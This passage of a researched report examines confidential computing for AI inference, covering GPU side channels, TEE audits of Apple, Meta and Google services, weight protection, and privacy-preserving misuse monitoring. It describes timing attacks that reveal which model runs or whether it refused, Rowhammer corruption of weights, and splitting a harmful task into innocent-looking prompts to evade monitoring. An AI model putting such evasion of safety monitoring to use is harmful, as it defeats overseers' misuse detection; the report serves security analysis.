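Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a Hopper GPU. Operators can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers. The researchers found that the partitions shared both the counters used to decide when to move a page of memory to the GPU and the driver that moves it. By timing these moves, a customer in one partition could identify the language model running in another with about 90% accuracy or better, and could estimate the length of the text that model processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

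NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers object that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink. They did not attack confidential mode. In their tests, customers used containers that shared a driver, whereas in confidential mode each virtual machine loads its own.

An attacker using one GPU can also learn about a model running on another GPU in the same server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one GPU's reads from the server's memory while a language model ran on another. Both GPUs used the same memory controller, so the model's traffic slowed the reads. From these timings, an attacker could estimate the length of each answer, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and actual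 lengths. For models whose refusals are short, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

The attack worked only when the model constantly moved data to the server's memory, and it failed against a production setup with vLLM. The software also failed to separate one request from the next about a third of the time. The tenants were ordinary processes, containers or user accounts, not confidential virtual machines. A malicious host would hardly need this method, since it can watch the bounce buffer directly.

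In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) examined the unit that handles memory instructions in V100, A100 and H100 GPUs. When two processes shared an H100, one could slow the other's matrix multiplication by up to 563 times. Han and Talbot also recovered an AES key by timing a program that performed the encryption. The sharing tests used NVIDIA's ordinary service for running several processes on one GPU, not confidential mode. In confidential mode, the attacker would usually first have to get code into the virtual machine that has the GPU.

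Rowhammer attacks on GPUs face the same obstacle. Researchers have used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an ordinary NVIDIA workstation GPU without a confidential mode, but their program had to run on that GPU. Such flips can ruin a model's answers by changing its weights. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, so its protection against these errors depends on error correction and on keeping other people's code off the GPU.

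If a model owner runs several customers' programs in one confidential virtual machine, the hardware still keeps the host out but does not separate the customers from one another, so they could attack each other on the GPU.

### Who has to apply the defences

| Problem | Chip maker | Cloud operator | Developer of the AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks through access patterns | Separate the caches better and let virtual machines forbid page blocking | Can do little if it is itself the suspect | Use an oblivious tokenizer and constant-time cryptography |
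| Readable GPU queue information | NVIDIA has to change its drivers, and perhaps its firmware | Install the updates | Load the updated driver in the virtual machine |
| Flaws such as StackWarp or errors in the TDX module | Release fixes | Install them | Reject machines without them |
| Leaks between tenants on a GPU | Stop partitions from sharing counters | Give each customer a whole GPU and separate memory controllers | Keep other customers' code out of the virtual machine |

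Hornetz and colleagues didn't test the hardware changes proposed in the first row. One change, which requires new chips, would let the caches hold the host's and the virtual machine's copies of the same line side by side, so that reading one wouldn't disturb the other. Software inside the virtual machine could also watch for the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses that TDXRay causes, but it might raise false alarms when the server is busy.

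The operator has to install many of these fixes, even though the hospital doesn't want to trust it. Attestation partly solves this problem. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how Intel releases updated components, operators deploy them, and users can then check for them through attestation. But someone still has to examine the tokenizer's code for leaks.

Some developers accept that task. After T-Time, another timing attack on TDX, the blockchain developer Flashbots promised in *T-time attack analysis* to audit all the code in its TEEs and make sure that key generation and other operations on secrets run in constant time. An AI service has to go further, because its secrets include every word of the hospital's prompt.

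## How do AI companies use this hardware, and what must their users still trust?

In many consumer services built on TEEs, a single company owns the model and runs the server, unlike in the hospital example, where two companies split these roles. Meta writes the WhatsApp app, runs the AI model, owns the servers and guards the buildings, and it is also the party users want to keep out. These services differ most in how much they let outsiders check.

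### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for the models on an iPhone. At first it ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware there: Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Titan, Google's security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google Cloud, say that Intel and NVIDIA also worked on the platform.

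Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and that software reads the request inside a confidential virtual machine. An isolated process handles the incoming network data. The attested keys are in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so an attacker who takes over the isolated process with a malformed request doesn't also get the keys. Apple also restarts the shared model software at short intervals, which limits how long an intruder can stay.

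To guard against side channels, Apple supplements the TEE by subjecting the host's software to the same inspection as the software inside the virtual machine. A host needs altered software to watch a virtual machine's memory accesses. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google server in the system, so a genuine Intel machine that isn't listed would not qualify.

Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. An attacker who extracted an Intel key, as in TEE.fail, would therefore also need to defeat a second vendor's attestation. This requirement protects less against Google if one of the two attestations comes from Titan, because Google both makes that chip and runs the data center.

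Apple promises to publish all the programs, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers through its bug bounty. No other company compared here offers as much. But Apple said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer, and it named no independent audit.

### Meta's Private Processing

Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says the features must be optional and that people must be able to stop others from using AI on messages in their most sensitive chats. The system combines AMD processors that use SEV-SNP with NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode, according to Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, an article by a former WhatsApp engineer.

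In May 2026, Meta added Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for conversations with its chatbot. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) points out that other conversations with the chatbot reach Meta in readable form. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) describes the route an Incognito Chat prompt takes. A relay run by another company, Fastly, removes the user's internet address. An anonymous credential then shows that the request comes from a WhatsApp user without showing which one, and the TEE decrypts the prompt.

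Web search queries leave the TEE. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, and says it doesn't link them to the user. But 500 characters are enough to describe a patient's age, illness and drugs.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports on an independent audit before launch. It found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. The firm describes four in detail:

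- **Settings:** The system loaded some settings after taking the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used them to load malicious code that logged every message, and attestation would still have succeeded. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.
- **Fake devices:** The hypervisor gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware. The measurement didn't cover these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device with access to private memory. Meta's startup software now verifies them.
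- **Old firmware:** The app accepted whatever version number the AMD firmware reported, which compromised firmware could have faked. The app now takes the version from a certificate that AMD signs.
- **Old evidence:** The attestation contained nothing from the user's phone. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have reused its evidence and keys on their own server indefinitely. The attestation now includes a random value from each connection, which prevents such replays. According to Sardar and colleagues, it doesn't prevent the relay attacks described earlier.

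Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. None of the four flaws above was in the AMD or NVIDIA hardware, so checking only that the hardware was genuine would not have protected users against them.

Meta publishes the identities of approved hosts in external logs, and outsiders can read the audit report. But they can't yet fully reproduce the virtual machine images from source code, so they can't independently confirm everything the images contain.

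### Google's Private AI Compute

Google uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP for the parts of its service that receive and route requests, and runs the Gemini models on its own TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the TPU platform, which it doesn't call a TEE, has been hardened to provide "comparable" security, starting with the sixth generation of TPUs, and that nobody can log in to run commands on it.

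A relay run by another company hides the user's address. The phone then checks the attestation of a front-end server and opens an encrypted connection that ends in that server's confidential virtual machine. The front end decrypts the prompt and sends it over another encrypted connection to the next service, and eventually to the TPU.

The phone checks only the front end directly. Google's systems check the other machines against internal reference values and then give them the keys they need to join. Users therefore depend on Google to run this part of the attestation honestly.

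Google publishes hashes of the programs that handle the data, so an auditor can confirm that the program in the ledger is the one they reviewed. In 2025, Google planned a later release that would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the review found that timing differences in the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. NCC Group (2025) also notes that its coverage of several components was limited, including the attestation and encryption between the front end and the model servers. Users can't check this part themselves, so a complete review would have been most useful there.

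### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft opened a preview of confidential inference on Azure in September 2024, for the speech-recognition model Whisper. The service ran on AMD processors and H100 GPUs. The customer's software encrypted each recording, and a key service released the decryption key only to virtual machines that passed attestation. Microsoft said it would record the relevant code and key policies in a ledger that auditors could examine.

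OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while the hardware processes them, but as with any TEE, the chip has to decrypt them to run the model. The service is still at too early a stage to compare with the others.

| Service | Hardware | Where the prompt is decrypted | What outsiders can inspect | Independent audit |
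|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Google Cloud | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Titan | Confidential virtual machine | All programs and some live servers, as promised by Apple | None named |
| Meta | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | Confidential virtual machine | Audit report and a log of approved hosts | Trail of Bits: 28 issues, eight of high severity |
| Google | AMD SEV-SNP, hardened TPUs | Front-end virtual machine, then later services and TPUs | Hashes of programs | NCC Group: timing leak in the relay, with limited coverage of some parts |
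| Microsoft, 2024 preview | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | Confidential virtual machine | Ledger of code and key policies | None known |

### Protecting the weights

All these companies say their services protect users' data. The 2025 study by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also covers weights, which it treats separately. If the cloud provider decrypts the hospital's prompt before passing it to the TEE, the weights may still be safe, but the provider can read the prompt. To prevent this, the hospital has to encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

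The study describes two ways to include an accelerator, such as a GPU. In the first, the accelerator supports confidential computing itself, and there are two versions of this:

- The accelerator alone holds the key. Software on the processor only forwards encrypted data, so the processor doesn't need a TEE.
- The processor and the accelerator each have a TEE and share an encrypted channel, as with the H100.

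The version with one TEE would remove much of the software that users have to trust. It might also prevent the host from recovering prompts by watching the tokenizer, but only if tokenization happened on the accelerator or the user's computer.

The second way is a bridge, which lets a company use accelerators without confidential features, so it could run its model on more kinds of chip. The processor's TEE takes exclusive control of the accelerator. Either the hardware allows only that TEE to reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE and the accelerator belongs to it. The accelerator must still isolate its memory and disable debugging. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not airtight. Data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone who tapped the connection could copy the weights as they were loaded.

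The program that loads the weights should contain no secrets, so that every party can inspect it, and should work with many models, so that one careful review can cover several of them. The parties also have to agree on who builds the program, because whoever builds it could add a hidden function. Reproducible builds solve this problem. If the parties can't make the build reproducible, the study suggests using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code.

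A developer can keep the decryption key with its cloud provider, on its own server or inside the TEE. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but it is vulnerable to the account takeover described earlier. RAND's top two security levels effectively require the key to stay inside the TEE. This is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart. For especially dangerous models, the developer can also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

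No leading developer appears to have publicly reported protecting its most capable model's weights this way in production. The study proposes a design and reports no deployment. Google runs Gemini on its hardened TPUs, but it owns both the weights and the machines, and its document is about user data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, lists better security for weights as one benefit of such systems. Developers may be using TEEs for their weights without saying so, since they have good reasons not to describe their defenses.

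### What users still have to trust

All these services depend on a chip maker's keys and firmware. Apple reduces this dependence by requiring evidence from two vendors, but a flaw in the NVIDIA GPU could still expose a request while the GPU processes it.

Users also have to trust the code that the company approves, including future updates. On WhatsApp, Meta also supplies the app that checks the server. The app's source code sets the minimum firmware version, for example. A malicious update to the app could skip the check or copy messages directly from the phone, and server hardware would not prevent this.

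Incidents at two smaller AI providers in November 2026 show how approved software can fail. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that attackers breached a Phala server while it was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At NEAR AI, the TEE worked as designed, but an attacker ran malicious code by exploiting flaws in two programs inside it, the provider's proxy and SGLang, which served the model.

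Volunteers reviewing NEAR AI's software had noticed in August that some control functions needed no password, but they missed the flaws that let the attacker reach and exploit those functions. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers share. Open code is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone competent has studied it and the provider has acted on the findings.

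The physical security of the data center matters because interposers can defeat the processors' memory encryption. Trail of Bits raised this risk in its audit, and Meta added controls on which processors the app would trust. Those controls don't stop Meta's staff from tampering with an approved server.

Users of services with a relay must also trust the relay's operator not to collude with the AI company. The relay receives the user's address but can't read the prompt, while the company's systems process the prompt without receiving the address. If the two shared their records, they might be able to match addresses to prompts by the time and size of the requests.

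### The dispute over encrypted messages

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argues in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) that TEEs don't resolve the conflict between AI and secure messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation have the keys, which mathematically guarantees that the messaging company can't read it. Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone, because the messages don't go to a company server. When the computation runs on a company server, they question whether a TEE can replace encryption's mathematical guarantee.

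The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, says in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that a TEE has to simultaneously keep data on the machine, run exactly the software the user expects, and prove this to someone without access to the hardware. In the article, dkg considers these guarantees unreliable against an adversary as powerful as Meta and recommends running the AI on the user's own device. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, written by encryption researchers and published by Tech Policy Press, also concludes that TEEs can't meet the strict standard of end-to-end encryption.

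Trail of Bits found serious flaws in Meta's implementation, and Meta could fix the most serious ones. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers pay rigorous attention to the details. Barczentewicz's *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* calls Incognito Chat "a new bar for confidential AI" but notes that its transparency is still partial.

The critics are right that a TEE gives a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encryption. An interposer on one of Meta's servers might reveal a message processed in a TEE, but Meta could not read an end-to-end encrypted message even if it put an interposer on every server it owns. Mark Zuckerberg's comparison of Incognito Chat with end-to-end encryption hides this difference.

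But the reply is persuasive for people who would use a cloud chatbot anyway. Pasting a conversation into an ordinary chatbot gives the provider a readable copy, which a court may later demand. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites a copyright lawsuit in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. A service that keeps no readable copies would have no comparable records to hand over. For someone whose messages would otherwise never leave their phone, the same feature adds a risk. The other people in the chat also take on that risk, perhaps without knowing it, which is a good reason to leave such features off until everyone agrees.

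### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

AI companies also monitor prompts for misuse, such as attempts to write malicious software. A user can divide a harmful task into prompts that each look innocent, so companies have wanted to keep prompts for a while and examine them together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention.

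Automated checks can look for patterns without showing the prompts to the company's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes such a system, called Private Safety Processing:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and the model's answers on its own systems. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.
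2. Automated software examines related interactions together.
3. If it detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share some of them with OpenAI to appeal.

OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. It keeps these for staff to review because the law requires it to report such material.

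Anthropic has developed a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, the data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, and alerts go straight to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff. This should work well if one employee of a hospital is misusing the model, but less well if the customer itself is misusing it, unless Anthropic also learns of the alert.

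A TEE could strengthen these systems by proving which monitoring program reads the prompts and what it can send out. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali of OpenAI, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy. Suppose each alert can name one of 16 types of activity and one of four severity levels. That makes 64 possible alerts, so each one carries at most six bits, far too little to contain a patient's record. The program would also have to limit how often it sends alerts, because thousands of them together could carry much more.

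Even a six-bit alert can reveal something private if the company chooses the wrong categories. For example, a program could flag everyone who asks about abortion or trade unions without revealing their prompts. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the encrypted messenger Signal, objects to such monitoring in general. It also notes that he runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. If the company published its list of categories and the monitoring program, outsiders could look for political or medical categories, but publication would also help criminals avoid detection.

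False alarms are harder to correct when the company can't see the prompts. A toxicologist at the hospital might ask many legitimate questions about poisons and trigger an alert. OpenAI's staff couldn't tell from the alert's category and severity that the questions were harmless, so the hospital might have to show them some of the records it wanted to keep private.

Consumer services have a further problem because individual users usually have no security department that keeps records. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that people using Incognito Chat put a lot of trust in the AI not to mislead them. Tech Times points out that if the AI gives someone dangerous medical advice and the conversation then disappears, neither Meta nor an investigator can check what it said. Barczentewicz accepts that human review becomes harder but thinks Meta made the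 right choice. Letting users save a copy on their own phones would preserve some evidence without giving Meta access, but this would not help investigators if the user deleted the copy or chose not to report the harm.
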